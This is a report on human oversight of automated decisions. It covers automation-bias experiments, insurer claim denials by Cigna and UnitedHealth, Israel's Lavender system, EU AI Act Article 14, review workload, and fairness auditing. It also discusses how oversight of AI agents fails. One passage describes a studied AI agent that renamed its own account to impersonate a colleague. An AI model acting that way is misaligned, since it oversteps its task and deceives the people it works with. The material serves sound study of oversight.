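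Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures, here of different races and social positions. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first appeared to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test seemed to change which races people preferred for which jobs, not how closely they followed the AI. An employer could try it but should not rely on it as a safeguard.

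The results reflect less badly on the participants because the candidates were equally qualified. With two good candidates and one place left, taking the AI's suggestion is a reasonable way to choose, and no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination appears only in the totals, so the assessor has to give reviewers matched candidates and count their choices by group.

The published figures may also overstate how well the participants performed. In 345 of 2,300 trials, the participant picked the unsuitable candidate, whose résumé was for a different occupation and whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded these trials because the participants had evidently not paid attention, but an employer can't exclude such decisions from its own hiring.

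### Professionals who ignored much of the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern among professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had members of the public add up numbers as fast as they could and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained programs to predict the results, as an employer or a bank might. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

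Next, 1,411 staff from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both versions to the same limited extent. Even when the program rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice, and report finding no automation bias.

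The discriminatory advice still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair version removed this gap, while the generic version turned it into a bias against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The participants in Wilson's experiment followed nearly all the advice and these professionals ignored much of it, but neither group reliably separated bad advice from good. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overturned 45% of decisions regardless of quality would correct 22 or 23 of the system's 50 errors and reverse about 428 of its correct decisions. A high override rate can look like vigilance, so an assessor needs to know how many overrides were right.

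The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory program. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either program completely. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Planted cases can provide some of that feedback, because the assessor knows the correct answers.

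### More accurate systems and less attentive reviewers

A better system can leave reviewers with less reason to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of AI advice in recruitment, Dell'Acqua argues that people have more incentive to delegate as an AI improves. His results suggest that the best combined performance of human and AI may require a lower-quality AI, depending on the effort, learning and skills of the people who use it.

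For example, suppose an old system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong and its reviewers, who expect mistakes, catch 60% of them, leaving 200 uncorrected. A new system gets 200 wrong, but its reviewers have mostly stopped looking and catch 5%, leaving 190. The new system makes far fewer mistakes, but almost as many people receive a wrong decision. If its mistakes are also more consistent, as the research on larger models suggests for easy tasks, more of those 190 people will get the same wrong answer if they apply again.

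This doesn't happen with every upgrade. If the reviewers of the new system caught even a third of its errors, only 133 people would receive a wrong decision. But a catch rate measured on the old system doesn't predict the rate on the new one, so the organisation has to test its reviewers again after an upgrade, ideally once they have had a few months to get used to the new system.

### Michigan's fraud findings

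Michigan's unemployment agency provides evidence from outside the laboratory. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS applied programmed rules and was not an AI model. It decided some cases alone and others with some staff involvement, and the state later reviewed both kinds.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
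|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| The computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so we can't conclude that staff prevented half of the errors. For instance, the computer may have decided alone mainly when claimants did not respond, and those cases may have had weaker evidence from the start. The second row also covers only about half of the 28,000 cases with staff involvement, because the review was still under way in May 2017. "Some" involvement could mean anything from a proper investigation to a click.

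The reasons for the reversals are more informative. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes nearly 5,000 of the 6,872 reversals in the staff group (72%) to the agency's practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. Someone who had worked for only part of the quarter therefore appeared to have hidden earnings while claiming.

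Staff had been involved in all of these cases and let the practice through. Without the reversals it caused, this group's reversal rate would have been about 13%. The staff may well have caught other mistakes, but this one was the agency's own method, so a reviewer who applied it correctly would have found nothing wrong with the file. Planted cases would not have exposed it either if the agency had used averaging to set the correct answers. The answers in such a test have to come from better evidence, such as weekly payroll records, and someone outside the office should check that the method is lawful.

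A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed findings that relied on it unless the employer supplied wages for each week, and employers often didn't. Staff also couldn't have prevented every reversal. In 15% of them the agency obtained new information from the claimant, and in 7.5% the information had arrived after the decision. In another 5%, however, the agency had not overpaid the claimant at all, so there could be no fraud.

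### Should the law require human oversight?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial tools. He argues that the requirement also lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. After a wrong decision, the agency can blame the reviewer who approved it, and the reviewer can blame the software.

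Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that human oversight can work. Drivers have taken over when their autonomous cars were heading into danger, British child welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice, and millions of people have spotted chatbots' mistakes. In each example, people could probably see the danger or knew something the system did not. A reviewer who sees one plausible refusal after another has neither advantage unless the office gives them better information than the system had.

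The article accepts that oversight fails in many applications. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice. It proposes that the AI Act require tests of human oversight. Like Green's proposal, this would make an organisation produce evidence before it relies on reviewers, but Green would also have the agency justify using an algorithm at all.

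The Act does not go as far as either of them. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
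- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that these people must catch. The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, given the experiments. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong but still made errors, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew the generic program might lead them to discriminate but still did so. The power to override or stop a system is more useful, but only to someone who has noticed that something is wrong.

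The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of false matches will together catch 64% if their errors are independent, but only 40% if they miss the same ones. Pairs in Skitka's study did no better than individuals, but they worked as a crew, so that result doesn't show that separate checks would fail. An assessor can test whether two reviewers miss the same false matches by planting some, giving both reviewers the same set, and comparing their misses.

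Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October it had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and was still developing the rest. Until the rest are published, an organisation has to decide for itself how many planted errors its reviewers must catch.

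## Setting how long review takes and which decisions wait for a person

Reviewers can only catch errors in files they have time to read. An assessor can work out how many files that is before the system goes live:

cases reviewed per day = reviewers × working minutes per day ÷ minutes per case

Suppose a benefits office has ten reviewers who each spend 360 minutes a day on files, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. They can review 10 × 360 ÷ 12 = 300 cases a day. The office then installs a system that makes 3,000 decisions a day instead of 300, without hiring more reviewers.

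| What the office does | Result |
|---|---|
| Holds every decision until someone has spent 12 minutes on it | The queue grows by 2,700 cases a day |
| Checks every decision on the same day | Each check shrinks from 12 minutes to 72 seconds |
| Spends 12 minutes on 300 cases and lets the rest through | 2,700 decisions a day take effect without review |

After 20 working days, the queue in the first row would hold 54,000 cases, or 180 days of work. The office would need 100 reviewers to avoid all three results. A manager can also impose the 72-second check without meaning to, because a daily target for cleared files limits the time for each one.

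### What happens when reviewers hurry

In a small pilot study in 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested how speed affects radiologists. Five radiologists read some CT scans at their normal pace and others about twice as fast. They missed something important on 10% of the scans at the normal pace and about 27% at the faster one.

People also miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people watched for failures in an automated system that monitored engine gauges. They caught nearly all of the failures when they had nothing else to do, but only about a third when they also had to steer and manage fuel and the automation was consistently reliable.

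Reviewing every decision quickly can be better than reviewing a random sample carefully. Suppose 150 of the office's 3,000 daily decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of errors when they spend 12 minutes on each case but only 20% when they spend 72 seconds. Checking every decision quickly corrects 30 a day, while spending 12 minutes on each of 300 random cases corrects nine. If the reviewers overturn no correct decisions, the quick check does worse only when its catch rate falls below 6%.

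The rate could well fall that low for a systematic error. If the proof of someone's income is in a bank statement that takes five minutes to read, nobody will find the mistake in 72 seconds. So the office should run its test with planted errors at each speed it is considering.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records about PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a program used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. PxDx is ordinary software, not an AI model. It compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that are not on an approved list. Cigna's doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches.

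According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them denied 121,000. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. At the average rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors.

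Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) said PxDx is software that matches codes after treatment and is not AI or an algorithm. In *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Becker's adds that claims with the wrong code go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of Cigna's claims.

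Much of this is compatible with the report. A limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't determine how long a doctor spends on it, and 1% of a large insurer's claims can be very many. The parties disagree about whether the doctors examined anything.

Quick review also made it worthwhile to refuse more claims. Former executives said that rejecting a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheap ones. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Cigna estimated in a presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is probably less than a manual review would have cost.

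Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. A refusal made in one second may still be correct, so the time spent on each claim can't show whether Cigna had that right.

The courts have not settled it either. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) for a proposed class action in California, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna promised decisions by physicians and instead denied claims in batches without evaluating each one. Cigna (2025) denied violating the law in its formal answer, though it admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge had by then dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let part of the case proceed. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to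 Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that they argue until March 2027 about whether the case can cover a whole class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

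The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care when its doctors should have made the decisions. The company says naviHealth is not used to make adverse coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

Nobody has reported how long naviHealth staff spent on each case, and the dispute is more about how free they were to disagree with the predicted length of stay. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites press reports of internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If naviHealth enforced the target that strictly, giving staff more time per case would have changed little.

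According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs' remaining case is that UnitedHealth broke a promise in the plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but it ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and how an internal AI review board oversaw it.

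The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't establish that the tool caused the increase or that the denials were wrong. The parties were still gathering evidence in September 2026, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

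US regulators now require more information from insurers, but little of it concerns the quality of review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses figures on prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers in several public programmes had to publish these figures for the first time by 31 March 2026. They took about one day to answer a standard request, but this measures how long the patient waited and doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on the file, which may have been anywhere from a second to an hour.

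In January 2026 the federal government began testing technology-assisted prior authorisation for more services in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, in six states, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Texas's attorney general began investigating UnitedHealth's care denials in the autumn for breaches of consumer-protection and other state laws (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*).

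### Why appeals correct few errors

An organisation may accept hurried review because people can appeal. The share of refusals corrected on appeal is the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed.

KFF gives both numbers for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines requests for admission to nursing facilities, and PALTmed (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table is an allegation from the complaint against UnitedHealth, as Potter reports it.

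| Refusals | Appealed | Successful appeals | Share of all refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |

The 90% covers only refusals that somebody challenged, so it is not an "error rate" for nH Predict, as some people have called it. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. KFF adds that a reversal may mean the first request lacked a document. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to review their own refusals more carefully.

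Appeals leave many errors uncorrected. Insurers refused 4.1 million Medicare Advantage requests in 2024 and reversed about 380,000 of those refusals on appeal. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the refusals. If a fifth of those were wrong, that would be more than 700,000 errors, nearly twice the number of refusals reversed on appeal.

The AHA, which represents hospitals and has pressed for scrutiny of insurers, cites the inspector general's figures for naviHealth. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These requests were for admission, whereas Lokken's family is suing over care that stopped, and the figures don't show what part nH Predict played.

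ProPublica's article shows why so few people appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided in his favour, and Cigna paid. Most people would give up sooner over a bill of that size, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

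An appeal like his also corrects only one decision. The next patient gets the same refusal unless somebody compares the appeals and changes the rule.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10%.

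A: The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The commentary *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives an error rate of 10% to 20%. The 20-second and 10% figures come from anonymous officers, not from an official investigation.

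If the officers were right, the check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake but would pass every civilian man. The officer also spoke of handling dozens of targets a day. Fifty 20-second approvals take about 17 minutes, so a shortage of reviewing time may not fully explain the pace.

Governments have promised human control of AI without defining it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Arguably, a person could satisfy both wordings by approving a decision in 20 seconds.

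Mackiewicz wants clear rules that require human verification before lethal action. To be useful, such a rule would have to list what the person must verify and what evidence, other than the system's own output, they must use.

### Choosing which cases people review

An office that cannot review every decision may send human reviewers only the cases in which the system is least confident. This works well for random errors but can miss a systematic error completely.

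Suppose 250 of the benefits office's 3,000 daily decisions are wrong. In 150 of them, the system refuses a self-employed applicant because it has wrongly learned that irregular income means no entitlement. Its confidence score measures how well a case fits the patterns it has learned. These applicants fit this pattern closely, so each of these refusals scores 98%. The other 100 errors have various causes, and 90 of them are among the 300 cases with the lowest scores. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see.

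| Cases reviewed each day | Self-employed errors seen | Other errors seen | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 least confident | 0 | 90 | 54 |
| 300 at random | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 240 least confident, 60 at random | 3 | 73 | 46 |

Reviewing the least confident cases corrects the most errors each day, but the office still wrongly refuses 150 self-employed people a day. The mixed approach corrects eight fewer errors a day, though reviewers see about 65 of those refusals over 20 working days. If a reviewer notices what the refusals have in common, the office can change the rule and prevent all 150 errors a day.

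The office could also choose which decisions to review by the harm a mistake would do, and check every refusal. If one decision in ten is a refusal, there are 300 a day, and the original ten reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each. They would see all 150 of the self-employed errors, whatever the system's confidence. They would miss wrong approvals, so the office would still need to check a small random sample of approvals. In Medicare Advantage, where insurers refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, reviewers who checked only refusals would skip more than nine-tenths of the files.

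PxDx already works roughly like this. It pays matching claims automatically and sends the rest to a doctor, which protects patients only if the doctor opens the file.

If reviewers can't check even all the refusals before they take effect, they should start with those that could leave someone without a home or urgent treatment. The office has to define for itself which consequences count as most serious and rank the refusals accordingly, because a system that gets a case wrong may also get its seriousness wrong.

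### Letting the system act first

Some decisions can take effect at once because the organisation can undo them later. Cigna argues similarly that PxDx reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient is left with a bill, which the insurer can cancel. But van Terheyden waited seven months for a reversal, and most people never ask for one.

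Undoing an AI agent's errors is also harder than it sounds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents and asked whether restoring an agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough. Restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model classified the runs, and the study looked only at failures, so it does not show how often agents fail.

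In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location through the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back. Wang and colleagues also note that a restored agent may repeat completed actions, including payments. Before letting an agent act without approval, an assessor should therefore list everything the agent can change outside its own memory and test whether staff can reverse each change.

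A delay before the harmful step can avoid this difficulty. Suppose an office wrongly decides to end 25 people's benefits every day, and a statistical check reveals the pattern after just over three days. If each decision takes effect only after 14 days, the office can freeze the pending ones and nobody loses money. The notice period also lets people object while they still have an income.

The freeze is essential. If the office takes another 90 days to correct the system and lets pending decisions take effect in the meantime, only the 350 people whose cases are still pending at the end are spared, out of about 2,330.

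### When waiting does more harm

A delay protects people who already receive benefits, but it harms new applicants who have no income while they wait. With the full queue described at the start of this section, someone who applied after 20 working days would wait another 180 working days, or more than eight months.

A rough calculation can show how long review can take before the delay outweighs the benefit. Suppose full review would catch 90 wrong refusals a day, each of which would otherwise leave someone without money for 100 days. Review then prevents 9,000 days without money for each day's applications. If all 3,000 applicants need the money and have to wait for their decision, a three-day wait cancels this benefit. Approving people at once and holding only the refusals avoids most of that waiting.

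Delays in health care can do more damage than that. KFF reports that some patients wait much longer than the median of one day, sometimes with serious health consequences. In a July 2025 poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years. Requiring doctors to study every request could lengthen these delays unless insurers hired more doctors.

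Approving each action individually is even less practical for AI agents. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 1,800 an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to check an action can check 120 an hour, so checking every action would take 15 people per agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

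Breeden of the Bank of England raised doubts about human approval of every action in shopping and payments as well as in trading. So far, AI agents have mainly recommended purchases while people carried out the transaction, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that step. She asks how a customer can securely authorise many transactions at once, and who is liable when one is wrong or fraudulent.

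A customer could approve limits instead of individual purchases. An agent that refills a fridge might be allowed to spend up to £100 a week at two named shops, but have to ask before buying anything it cannot return. If it systematically chose the wrong products, the customer would lose at most £100 a week until they looked at the receipts. A bank or benefits office could similarly cap the number of refusals its system can make each day before it has to wait for a person.

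## Detecting a systematic error in operation, stopping it and correcting it

A daily cap limits how many people a faulty system can refuse, but somebody still has to find the fault. The earlier estimate of harm assumed that a benefits office needs 3,120 decisions to notice that it approves 50% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. That number comes from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

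cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding the gap when it exists. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group. The number changes a great deal with the size of the gap and the size of the affected group:

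| Approval rates | Affected group's share of applicants | Decisions needed | At 20 a day | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | Half | 770 | 38 days | Under a day |
| 50% and 45% | Half | 3,120 | 156 days | 3 days |
| 50% and 49% | Half | 78,400 | Nearly 11 years | 78 days |
| 50% and 45% | One in 20 | 16,300 | Over 2 years | 16 days |

An error that affects everyone in a group shows up much sooner. An office that approves half of its applicants would refuse ten self-employed people in a row by chance only about once in a thousand times.

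### Why daily checks need a different test

The formula assumes that the office checks the results once, after the last case is in. A manager will want to check every day, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. An office that tests a fresh batch of decisions every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year even if its system treats everyone equally.

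Repeatedly testing a growing set of decisions has a similar effect. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that stopping at the first significant result can lead to a false positive rate of 100% if the data keep coming. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a survey in which the tested traits had no effect, and checked the results after every ten respondents. The ordinary test gave far too many false positives, while a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, kept the false positive rate below 5%.

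*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequential test in which an auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and examines decisions in pairs, one from each group. Before looking at a pair, she bets part of her money that the first group's applicant got the benefit and the other applicant didn't. She wins the amount she bet if she is right, loses it if the reverse happened, and keeps her money if both applicants got the same answer.

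If the approval rates are equal, the game is fair. Someone who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long she plays. The auditor can therefore check her total after every pair and declare the system unfair as soon as she has £20.

If she stakes 10% of her money each time and the approval rates are 50% and 45%, she wins on 27.5% of pairs and loses on 22.5%. Her money grows by about 0.25% per pair, compounded, and reaches £20 after roughly 1,200 pairs on average, or 2,400 decisions. But 10% is the best stake only for a gap of this size and direction, and a real auditor doesn't know the size or direction in advance. In the published method, she adjusts the stake after each pair based on earlier results, so she will usually need more cases than this.

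Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. The ordinary tests either raised far too many false alarms or, with a stricter threshold for each new batch, usually took longer to find the bias. The betting test's guarantee also held when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, which is useful because developers often update models already in use.

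A regulator may allow a small gap between groups. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether an outside auditor could tell if a gap exceeded such a limit. When the true gap was close to the limit, the audit often ended without an answer because the auditor could submit only a limited number of cases.

### What monitoring can miss

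A gap in approval rates doesn't prove that any decision was wrong, since a smaller share of one group may be entitled to the benefit. Decisions can also be wrong when the rates are equal. It is better to compare approval rates only among entitled people, but the office then has to find out who they are.

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 5% of entitled people in one group and 10% in the other. The formula gives a required sample of about 430 entitled people per group. If half of all applicants are entitled, the office has to recheck around 1,725 files. The fast office receives that many in under two days, but ten reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each file need almost six days. Making decisions even faster would not shorten the check, because its length now depends on how fast the reviewers work.

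An employer may never learn whether it was wrong to reject an applicant, because that person doesn't get to do the job. The lender that refuses all self-employed applicants has the same problem, and the employer could likewise hire a random few of the people it would normally reject.

The office may also have no record of who belongs to the affected group, because few forms ask about every characteristic that could matter. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level should also expect one false alarm on average. To allow for this with the betting test, she could play a separate game for each group and raise the target from £20 to £400. This takes about twice as many pairs, because 400 is 20 squared.

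None of these tests helps if nobody runs them, or if the results go to people who don't read them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The fault was systematic, because one server mishandled every order of a certain type, although the software was not AI and the fault was not a bias against any group of people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

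Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a function that counted completed trades to detect when an order was finished. Knight moved that function in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

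| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Staff install the new code in stages. A technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | Trading begins. Seven servers work correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending orders after the customers' orders are complete. Senior staff see a large position building up in one account. |
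| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then start running Power Peg as well. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop. Knight has made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. |

The account had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

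By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At a steady pace, these positions would have grown by nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped trading within the first second. A limit of $100 million would have taken about 40 seconds to trigger. If losses rose in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost around $7 million by that point.

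### Controls that could have limited the damage

A circuit breaker halts or slows an automated system when the system crosses a preset limit. The limit can apply to the number of decisions, the money at stake or the relation between inputs and outputs. Knight made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so comparing the orders entering its router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault at once.

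A breaker is much less useful against a small bias. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a day, normally refuses about 500 people, and sets its system to stop above 560 refusals. Chance alone would almost never cause a stop. But a bias of five percentage points against half of the applicants would add only 25 refusals a day, so the total would pass 560 on about one day in 80. The office needs the breaker for sudden failures and the comparison between groups for biases too small to trigger it reliably.

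Each alert needs a named person who must respond to it. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, but it had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An organisation can set its system to pause if nobody responds within a set time. It also has to keep false alarms rare, or people will start acknowledging alerts without investigating them.

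In a staged release, a new version handles a small share of the work before it takes over completely. Knight installed its code in stages, but the stock exchange program began only on 1 August, so the early stages apparently had no relevant orders to process. A stage is useful only if it handles real cases and someone compares the results with those of the old version.

Giving a new version a smaller share of cases can reduce harm even though its faults take longer to detect. Suppose the new version wrongly refuses an extra 5% of applicants. If it handles half of the cases at the fast office, a comparison with the old version exposes the fault in about three days, and it wrongly refuses 78 people in that time. If it handles one case in 20, the comparison takes 16 days, but it wrongly refuses only about 41 people.

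The old version also has to work when staff return to it. Knight's staff reasonably guessed that the new code was at fault, but removing it made matters worse. They could have discovered this beforehand by practising the return on a copy of the system. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists several simpler precautions that Knight lacked, including a second technician to check the installation and written instructions for serious incidents. The SEC said staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

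Stopping a system also causes problems. During the Flash Crash, so many trading firms paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers, and a benefits office that halts its system needs another way to pay people.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

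### A biased health algorithm

Knight's staff could see the error but failed to stop it, whereas the main difficulty with human bias is often detecting it. Mullainathan argues from two studies he worked on that algorithms are easier to fix than people. To study employers, he and Marianne Bertrand created a large bank of fictitious résumés, searched job advertisements every day, faxed applications and set up telephone numbers with voicemail. After months, they found that applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. In the other study, testing the algorithm was more like running it on hundreds of thousands of patients, one after another, and comparing the results by race.

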